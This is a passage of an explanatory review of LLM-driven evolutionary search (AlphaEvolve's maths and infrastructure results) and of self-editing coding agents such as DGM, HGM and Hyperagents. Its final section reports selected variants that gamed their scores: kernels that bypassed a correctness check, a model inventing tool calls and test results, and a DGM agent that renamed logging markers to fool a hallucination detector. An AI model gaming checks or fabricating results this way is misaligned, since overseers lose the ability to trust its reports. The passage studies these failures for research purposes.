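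Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that construct an answer directly are better suited to highly symmetric objects, which take little code to describe, while evolved search programs are better suited to irregular ones.

Search mode solves a problem for one size at a time. In generalizer mode, the program must work for any size, and its score is an average over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode on Kakeya sets in finite number systems. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, the search found a construction that slightly improved the best known bound for infinitely many prime numbers. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for the construction's size and wrote a proof. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the proof into a form that the proof-checking software Lean could verify. The proofs in four and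 five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

They also found that programs generalised better when the prompt showed solutions only for small sizes. On a related problem, Nikodym sets, the search produced a construction too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The researchers simplified it by hand and got a better construction. Terence Tao, one of the four, is describing it in a separate paper.

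### Cost, parallelism and choice of model

To measure costs, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve repeatedly on a problem that is quick to score: finding the lowest possible peak of a function's convolution with itself. They varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20, with 100 runs at 2 threads and 10 runs at 20. With 20 threads, the search beat the published record much sooner but made more calls to the language model in total. Ten times as many threads make calls about ten times as fast, so a run that finished in a fifth of the time would still make about twice as many calls.

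They also compared an expensive model with a cheap one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it was 7 to 15 times cheaper overall if the calls were equally long. Beating the record with it cost a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

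Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones. Georgiev and colleagues think that weaker models add variety, although their ideas are usually worse. This fits Gurkan and colleagues' finding that a chain of mutations from a single model can get stuck among a few programs.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, but more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. AlphaEvolve found a method that multiplies 4×4 matrices, including those with complex numbers, in 48 multiplications.

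Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be repeated on larger and larger blocks. For n×n matrices, Strassen's method takes about n^2.807 multiplications and the new one about n^2.792, which is 12% fewer when n is 4,096.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, rather than the methods themselves. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one term per multiplication. Novikov and colleagues started from a standard program that looks for short sums by gradually adjusting numbers. A variant's score depended on the smallest number of terms it reached for several matrix sizes and on how many random starts reached that number. After 15 mutations, the program had new starting values, several kinds of random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and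 half values. The evaluator rounded every entry to a whole or half value, so a sum that was only approximately right would fail.

*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) sets out the Brent equations, which determine whether a matrix multiplication method is correct. For 4×4 matrices there are 4⁶ = 4,096 of them, and a computer can check them all in exact arithmetic.

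Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known multiplication method in 38 cases, improved on it in 14 and fell short in 2. In one of the 2, multiplying two 6×6 matrices, its method needs 156 multiplications, while a known method needs 153.

### Corrections to the claim of a first in 56 years

Novikov and colleagues presented the 48-multiplication method as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method, which uses 49, for 4×4 complex matrices. They acknowledged that some existing methods already used fewer than 49, but excluded them because they don't work on blocks and so can't be applied recursively to larger matrices.

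The priority claim does not seem to hold even with this exclusion. Moran and colleagues cite a 48-multiplication method for complex matrices that Kaporin published in 2024, and analyse it as a method of the same type. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, also mention a similar result from before AlphaEvolve.

Moran and colleagues prove that no change of coordinates can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's method. AlphaEvolve's method does have a version without complex numbers, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic worked out within weeks of the announcement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). Their version works in any number system that allows division by two. Moran and colleagues also prove that AlphaEvolve's method, unlike Strassen's,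 has no equivalent with only whole-number coefficients.

In 2026 Dumas and colleagues published a variant of the algorithm with smaller rounding errors. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the work besides the 48 multiplications to 204 additions, subtractions and scalings, but did not claim a measured gain in running time.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator could confirm that the method was correct, but no score in the loop measured its novelty, which depends on what other people have published.

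### The mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems where the aim is to construct an object with some extreme property. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. The improvements varied greatly in size:

| Problem | Better if | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of equal size in 11 dimensions | higher | 592 | 593 |
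| Side of a hexagon that holds 12 hexagons of side 1 | lower | 4.000 | 3.942 |
| Constant for sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1446 | 1.1584 |
| Constant for Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

The percentages describe a chosen set of problems, not open problems in general. Many of the records that AlphaEvolve matched may already be the best possible. Other records could be improved substantially. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962, but Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with another method. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer and got 0.961.

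Georgiev and colleagues later reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including some they had tried only briefly and some where the search failed. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, but expertise still mattered. On one problem, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction. They conclude that it is good at finding results that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably unsuited to problems where progress needs a deep new idea.

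### Gains in Google's infrastructure

Google has also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computers, where the score is often a measurement of speed or efficiency that can't be calculated exactly. All the figures come from Google.

Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave resources stranded, for example when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve used a simulator and records of past workloads to evolve the formula that ranks the machines available for each job. Novikov and colleagues tested the winning formula on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then deployed it and found that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The formula is a few lines long, and it cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine because Borg removes those from the list first.

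AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that runs on an accelerator chip, for the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. It evolved the rule for dividing large matrices into tiles and timed each variant on real chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes that engineers had collected, and the other half were held out for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time. Engineering time fell to days, from "several months" according to Novikov and colleagues, or from "weeks" according to Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

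AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its mutations, and it slightly sped up the training of the Gemini models that would write future ones. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say this feedback loop takes months.

In a third application, AlphaEvolve edited low-level code produced by a compiler and made one version of FlashAttention, a core calculation in language models, 32% faster. During the search, the evaluator compared each variant's output with that of the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

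The search also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and chip designers validated the change. But Google's standard design tools independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the early discovery may have added little to the finished chip.

### AlphaEvolve and its open-source counterparts in 2026

The 2025 announcement promised early access only to selected academics, but a year later AlphaEvolve also had commercial users. In *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems*, Kohli and Vahdat report that it is helping Google Cloud customers with machine learning, drug discovery, supply chains and warehouse design. They also list scientific uses, including correcting DNA sequencing errors and simulating power grids. They give no figures and do not explain how anyone checked the results, so their report is much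 weaker evidence than the 2025 cases.

Georgiev and colleagues name three open-source systems that appeared after AlphaEvolve:

- OpenEvolve reimplements AlphaEvolve's published design.
- ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, aims to find good programs with fewer samples.
- DeepEvolve searches the research literature for ideas before it changes the code.

With public code, outside researchers can record every variant in a run and study what the search selected.

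### When nobody needs to read the steps

The case for unattended search is that if a computer can check the final answer exactly, it doesn't matter whether the programs that led to it were elegant, lucky or full of mistakes. Similarly, anyone given two factors of a large number can multiply them to check that they are right, without knowing how they were found. Reading the programs might teach a mathematician something, but it would not make the answer more certain, and it would cost far more than a search that takes a few dollars.

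The check has to be complete as well as exact. GenProg's sorting test was exact but incomplete, so an empty list passed. The Brent equations are a complete check, because every solution is a correct way to multiply matrices. Somebody still has to read the evaluator and confirm that it checks the right property, but an evaluator is usually much shorter than the history of a run.

Scoring during the run can be looser if a complete check follows. In the sphere problem, Georgiev and colleagues scored arrangements by how much the spheres overlapped, using rounded decimals. Rounding can hide a tiny overlap, so a low score was not a proof. The published answer lists 593 points with whole-number coordinates in 11 dimensions. No two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the centre, so in the triangle that any two points make with the centre, the side between the points is at least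 as long as each of the other two. The angle at the centre is then at least 60°, which is the room two spheres need to touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs exactly, using whole-number arithmetic. A program that exploited the rounding could have wasted the run, but its answer would have failed this check.

The 48-multiplication method and the 593 spheres therefore meet the condition fully. Many of the bounds that come from step functions can also meet it, because a computer can work out the functions' values exactly. But Georgiev and colleagues also used evaluators that only approximated a mathematical requirement, for example by checking whether a function was positive at sample points, and the search sometimes found solutions that passed the check without meeting the requirement.

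Scores alone are not enough for results from generalizer mode to meet the condition, because a construction that works for many primes may fail for the next one. The Lean proof rules out such a failure for one construction in three dimensions. The results in four and five dimensions depend on proofs that people had to check.

The infrastructure results only partly meet this standard. Other code guarantees that the scheduling formula and the tiling rule cannot produce wrong output, but their measured benefits could change with the workload or the hardware. Experts had to check the final version of FlashAttention because agreement on random inputs does not prove agreement on all inputs, but nobody needed to read the earlier variants.

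Exact checking also covers only a program's answer, not what the program does while it runs. A variant that deletes files, as one of GenProg's did, causes the same damage whether or not its answer is correct. Programs that nobody has read therefore need to run in a restricted environment, even when their answers are easy to check.

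## Evolving agent designs and agents that edit their own code

A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold turns it into an agent by giving it instructions and tools, running the commands it writes and returning the results. Scaffolds consist of code and prompts, so a search can evolve a scaffold much as AlphaEvolve evolves a program.

Agents are harder to score. A computer can check an arrangement of spheres exactly, but it can only test an agent on a sample of tasks, and the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But an agent that writes code can also write mutations, including changes to its own scaffold.

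Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in 2024, evolves agents using a fixed meta-agent rather than letting them edit themselves. The meta-agent writes a new agent, an evaluator scores it on a benchmark, and the meta-agent uses the result when it writes the next one. Because the meta-agent doesn't change, if the search discovers a better way to edit files, only the new agents can use it.

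In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA, 2025), the same agent solves programming tasks and edits its own codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls SICA the first fully self-referential coding agent. Each new version of SICA builds on the best one so far. Other systems, such as Gödel Agent and Live-SWE-Agent, change their own code while running, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

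### From proofs to benchmark scores

A system that edits itself needs a rule for deciding which edits to keep. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict rule for the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine makes a rewrite only after proving that it will increase expected utility, taking into account the time spent searching for proofs. *Goedel Machines* shows that such rewrites are globally optimal, within the limits that Gödel's theorems place on what any system can prove.

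Nobody knows how to prove that a change to a coding agent will improve it. A tool for running tests, for example, may help in one project but confuse the agent in another, and its effect also depends on the language model using it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with an experiment. Its system, DGM, changes an agent's code and then measures how many programming tasks the new agent solves.

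Using benchmark scores instead of proofs makes self-editing practical, but scores are much weaker evidence. A proof would cover everything in the machine's formal description of its world, while a benchmark score covers a few dozen tasks and depends partly on luck.

### How DGM produces a new agent

The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and another that can only show or overwrite whole files. A run then produces 80 new agents, each a modified copy of an agent already in the archive.

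To choose a parent, DGM gives each agent a weight based on its score α, as a fraction of tasks solved, and on the number n of its children that can still edit code:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50%, and the second favours agents that have few children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with perfect scores are not eligible. For an archive of three agents, the calculation might look like this:

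| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 35% |

C has the best score, but B is more likely to become the next parent because it has fewer children. If none of them had children, A, B and C would have chances of 6%, 33% and 61%. The steep curve also magnifies the effect of luck. An agent that happens to score 50% instead of 40% gets nearly twice the weight.

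DGM next looks for something to improve. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analysed the parent's test logs, although they describe the parent as doing this itself. o1 received the parent's code, the log of a task the parent had failed, its attempted solution and the test results. They prompted o1 to propose one improvement to the parent's general coding ability, not a fix for that task, and to write it as a request that a software engineer could carry out. The parent then edited a copy of its own code in response to the request.

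The o1 model was also given the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so its output could have contained hints about the answer. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised tests. However, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a separate experiment on made-up tool use in which some variants gamed the score.

The evaluator tests the new agent in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-project problems that people have confirmed are solvable, the agent first attempts 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, an agent must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to attempt 50 more.

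DGM adds a new agent to its archive if the agent's code runs and the agent can still edit a codebase, however low its score. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of new agents passed this check. DGM discards the rest because they could not produce children.

An agent can change its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model's weights, the archive's rules, the choice of parents, the tests or the prompt for o1.

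### What the search gained

DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, so DGM roughly matched one good human-designed agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, DGM raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These figures are now mainly useful for comparing methods. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to edit their own code and solve SWE-bench tasks, and o3-mini, from early 2025, to solve the Polyglot tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, after an audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that some of the tests rejected correct solutions.

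The 200 tasks also come from only three Python projects, and 153 of them are from the web framework Django. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. About a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the full set, as one would expect from luck and overfitting.

The changes that won were mostly ones a human engineer might have made:

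- The file tool gained the ability to show a range of lines and to replace one passage of text, as long as that passage occurred exactly once in the file.
- The agent learned to check its own solution and try again, up to three times, if the solution was empty or changed only test files.
- Later versions produced several solutions and used a language model to choose the best.
- The agent kept a record of earlier attempts to consult on the next one.

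Some of these changes improve the agent by letting it spend more. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run than the starting one, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A comparison at equal cost per task would show how much of the gain comes from better design.

The check for test files also shows that a useful change can work on fewer projects than it seems to. Its first version recognised a test file if the path began with "tests/" or "test_", or ended with "_test.py". That works for projects such as Django that keep their tests in a single top-level folder, but it would miss "package/tests/test_x.py", a common layout elsewhere. This flaw would not have lowered the score on tasks from Django.

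### How much came from self-editing

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of DGM removed. In one version, the starting agent wrote every modification, as the fixed meta-agent does in ADAS. Another had no archive, and each new agent that could still edit code replaced its parent. A third kept the archive but always chose the agent with the highest score, as SICA does.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
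|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent writes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a bad change damaged the agent that wrote the next one, and the search gained almost nothing. In the full run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

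Without self-editing, when the starting agent wrote all the changes, DGM still made more than half of its gains, with 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. The remaining 10 or 11 points are the evidence that better coding agents were also better at editing agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of 10 is probably not just luck, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeats for the reduced versions. They estimate that a run on SWE-bench costs about $22,000 with self-editing and $10,000 without it.

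### Whether the evolved agents carry over

Zhang and colleagues then gave the winning agents a different language model or a different benchmark.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
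| Polyglot with o3-mini | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot with o3-mini | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* concludes that DGM finds general improvements. The agent evolved on SWE-bench supports this well, because it nearly matched the Polyglot-evolved agent on Polyglot and helped a newer model even more than the one it evolved with. The agent evolved on Polyglot does not support it well, because it gained 16.5 points with o3-mini but only about one with either Claude model. Most of its changes probably made up for weaknesses in how o3-mini used the original tools.

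Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well on the other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

DGM assumes that an agent that solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving its own code. This is plausible because both are programming, but fixing a bug in Django is a different job from redesigning an agent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and built HGM, a system that doesn't rely on it.

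For each agent in the family tree that a search produced, they compared the score the search had used to choose parents with the best score among that agent's descendants. If agents that scored well reliably had descendants that scored well, the two would be strongly correlated. For DGM the correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. For SICA it was 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot.

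HGM judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up every task that members of the clade have attempted and takes the fraction they solved:

clade score = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 and 22. Its clade score is 72/180, or 40%. Agent B solves only 24 of 60, but its children solve 33 and 36, so its clade score is 93/180, or about 52%. HGM ranks B above A, whereas a search based on the agents' own scores would rank A first.

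HGM's clade scores correlated more strongly with later success, at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues calculated each clade score without the branch that contained the best descendant, so that the same result didn't count on both sides of the correlation. These figures give more weight to agents whose predictions rest on more test results. Without the weighting, HGM's lead on SWE-bench was much smaller, with correlations of 0.512 for HGM, 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for DGM.

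Noise could explain part of the mismatch. If agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and a 60-task test adds noise of about 6 points, a measured score can have a correlation of at most about 0.62 even with something perfectly correlated with the true rate. A clade score draws on more tests, so it would predict better even if coding and self-improvement were the same skill, a statistical benefit Wang and colleagues also list. Their correlations show that one short test is a poor guide to an agent's descendants, but not how much of the gap comes from a real difference between the two abilities.

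### HGM's search and its results

DGM gives each new agent its tests straight away, even if it fails the first nine. HGM decides after each task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It creates one whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each.

To choose a parent, HGM draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's results make plausible, and picks the agent with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives an agent with few results a fair chance, because its plausible range is wide. The ranges narrow as the budget runs out. HGM chooses which agent to test next in the same way but uses only each agent's own results.

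At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate of its success rate, a value near the bottom of the plausible range. This guards against lucky scores and takes little extra computation. For example, an agent that solved all three of its tasks has a pessimistic estimate of about 32%, while one that solved 40 out of 60 has about 52%, so HGM would choose the second.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true potential of every clade could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. HGM only estimates a clade's potential, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate it but does not show that HGM's decisions come close to those of a Gödel machine.

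In a direct comparison, HGM, DGM and SICA started from the same agent, used the same newer models and ran up to 800 tests each. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM's final agent scored 56.7%, DGM's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%, although SICA broke down after 360 tests. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. HGM's lead over DGM is two tasks on each benchmark, far too few to show that it finds better agents. Its saving in computing time is more convincing. HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench against DGM's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot against 2,385. Some of that saving comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from how HGM chooses parents.

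A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini as its model, the agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 207 tasks from a related set, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so a good part of the gain carried over. The human-designed SWE-agent solved one task fewer with the same model, scoring 39.6%. This supports their claim that the agent matched human design, but doesn't show that it did better.

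### The same searches with 2026 models

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reran DGM and HGM with newer models. Both searches used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software problems. The paper then tested the finished agents on those 60 tasks and on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot that the searches had not used.

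They compared both with their own system, ELITE, which never scores its variants on tasks. In each round, a language model proposes seven improvements and applies each one to a separate copy of the same parent agent. It then reads all seven versions, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a single new agent that combines them. Automatic checks confirm only that the new agent runs and can use its tools.

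The results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash are averages of three runs, except for the last row:

| Method | SWE-bench Pro (same 60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE's seven versions, keeping the highest scorer (one run) | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

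DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the tasks they used for selection and almost nothing on other tasks. ELITE gained nearly as much on the same selection tasks without access to any scores, so overfitting may not fully explain the gains. The starting agent seems to have had weaknesses that were easy to fix. In one ELITE run, six of the first seven changes, each made separately, raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the other cut it to 3.3%.

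DGM's and HGM's agents did no better on the other benchmarks, perhaps because selection by score favours changes that suit the scored tasks. The last row of the table fits this explanation, with the highest score on SWE-bench Pro but a Polyglot score below the starting agent's. However, in another single run, a language model chose among the seven versions by comparing them in pairs, without any task scores, and the Polyglot score fell even further, to 46.0%. So the loss may come partly from keeping one version whole instead of combining several, or from chance.

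DGM and HGM did carry over to some extent to another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. Both gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and HGM gained 8 on Polyglot, though each had only one run. ELITE gained more on both benchmarks. Some of Ren's co-authors also worked on HGM, so a careless HGM comparison is less likely, but Ren and co-authors still chose the settings for the older methods they compared with their own. An independent repetition with more tasks would be valuable because the cost difference is large. An ELITE run with DeepSeek cost about $8, compared with $45 for DGM and $30 for HGM.

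ELITE also improved an established human design. Starting from mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7% to 83.3%, and it gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. Without ELITE's automatic checks, average scores across the three benchmarks fell below those of the starting agent.

### Letting the improvement procedure change

In DGM, the agent that carries out the edits evolves, but the procedure that decides what to improve is fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets that procedure evolve too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including the meta agent's own code. The archive and the choice of parents work much as in DGM.

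On Polyglot, the median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the tasks used for selection and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, similar to DGM's gains. Making the procedure editable made little difference there, probably because people had already designed DGM's fixed procedure for coding.

It made more difference in other fields. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. DGM had a median accuracy of zero with its original instructions, which were written for coding agents, and 59% after people rewrote them for the new task. Hyperagents reached 71% without such help, though the difference from the customised DGM was not statistically significant. When the meta agent could not change, median accuracy stayed at zero. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came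 from learning the format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether evolving a meta agent in one field made it better at improving agents in another. They took meta agents from runs on paper review and on designing rewards for robots, froze them, and had them produce 50 variants of an agent for grading mathematical proofs. The best variants reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with zero for those from the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 62%, while transferring only the task agent gave 10%. This is the most direct evidence so far that a search can improve the procedure that produces improvements, as well as the agents that solve tasks. The format problem also affects this test, because all the starting agents scored zero or close to it.

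The evolved meta agents wrote themselves tools for recording scores and a memory for lessons from earlier variants. In one entry, the meta agent noted that variant 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that variant 64 was more balanced. Such notes can help the search avoid repeating mistakes, but they can also record chance differences as lessons. The two variants' accuracies were 63% and 61%, and a test of around 100 papers is too small to show whether that difference is real.

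Other systems from 2026 change different parts of the procedure. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on evidence from several tasks and lineages. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), MetaSkill-Evolve updates an agent's skills frequently and the skill that controls the improvement process more slowly. Ren and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine as evolving its evaluation criteria along with its agents, which removes the protection of the fixed evaluator that Promptbreeder and DGM had.

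### Whether self-improvement speeds up

A system that improves its own ability to improve could in principle get better at an increasing rate. To show this, a search would have to produce larger gains per round as it went on, or at least stay ahead of a search with a less experienced improver.

Zhang and colleagues ran the second comparison for hyperagents. They continued the proof-grading search for 200 rounds with the meta agent free to change, once from the transferred hyperagents and once from the original one. The transferred hyperagents started ahead because of their experience in other fields, but by the end they reached a median of 64% and the original 61%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

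Repeated self-editing may help only if the underlying model is good enough. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP, 2024), a program that improves other programs edited its own code. Its average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models, according to *Dalek* (2026). An editor that makes more mistakes than improvements produces a worse editor for the next round.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer-reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them. They find no demonstration of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

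*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that gains from repeated self-revision level off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. Coding agents do level off in its data, but so did human programmers before they had AI tools. The paper accepts that its data cannot show whether a fixed set of reachable changes is the cause.

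## Documented cases of selected variants that gamed their scores

In an evolutionary search, the variant with the highest score may not have done the task at all. In early examples, GenProg produced a sorting program that returned empty lists, and Feldt's search produced brake controllers that applied forces large enough to overflow the simulation. In 2025 and 2026 the same thing happened in searches that used language models to write graphics code, coding agents, mathematical functions and rules for saving memory.

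### Kernels that escaped the correctness check

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. The evaluator checked each kernel's output against that of standard code and scored correct kernels by their speed. The company wanted kernels that would make AI models cheaper to train and run, and it claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on common operations.

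Outside users ran some of the published kernels, did not get the claimed speed, and traced the discrepancy to a flaw in the evaluation. Sakana AI then issued a correction saying that the search had found a way to exploit memory in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company said it had made the evaluation more robust and would revise its paper.

A flaw of this kind can arise when an evaluator computes the correct answer, releases the memory that held it, and then runs the candidate kernel. If the kernel is given the same memory for its output, the correct answer may still be there, and a kernel that computes nothing will then pass. Such a kernel will also be very fast, so a search that rewards speed will favour it over kernels that compute the answer.

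### DGM and the missing markers

DGM's agents on SWE-bench used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues print one such passage, which lists six passing tests in the Django project with a running time of 0.001 seconds and explains what each test confirmed, although no test had run. The invented log stayed in the agent's context, and according to Sakana AI the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

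Zhang and colleagues then used DGM to look for agents that don't invent tool calls. They ran the search for 150 iterations instead of 80. They gave each agent only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others.

The score depended on special markers that an agent's code recorded alongside the tool's name, input and result whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model later imitated a tool call in plain text, it would tend to copy the markers too, so the detector searched the model's text for them. For each task, an agent earned up to one point for a log with no made-up tool use and, if the log was clean, up to one more for using tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents and told them not to change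 the markers.

Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score of the run. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made it easier to tell when a tool had really run. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output if no real call had taken place. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution without gaming. Deleting an invented test result does prevent it from misleading the agent. However, the detector also relied on evidence in the model's text, so the deletions could raise the score even if the model invented tool calls as often as before.

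Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second rewrote the code that logged tool calls so that it recorded the same information under ordinary names such as "tool_invocation" instead of the markers. A comment in the code read "Use structured format instead of text markers". The detector still searched for the markers and found none, although the agent was still making up tool use. Anyone who took the top scorer from this run would have chosen agent 114 over agent 96 and lost the real progress that agent 96 had made.

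The researchers found the problem by reading the code changes, which DGM stores for every agent. Sakana AI says the markers disappeared "in some cases", so agent 114 may not have been the only one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions because they found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see them, but they give no rates. They report no further change to the scoring after agent 114, and Sakana AI says that preventing such behaviour needs more work.

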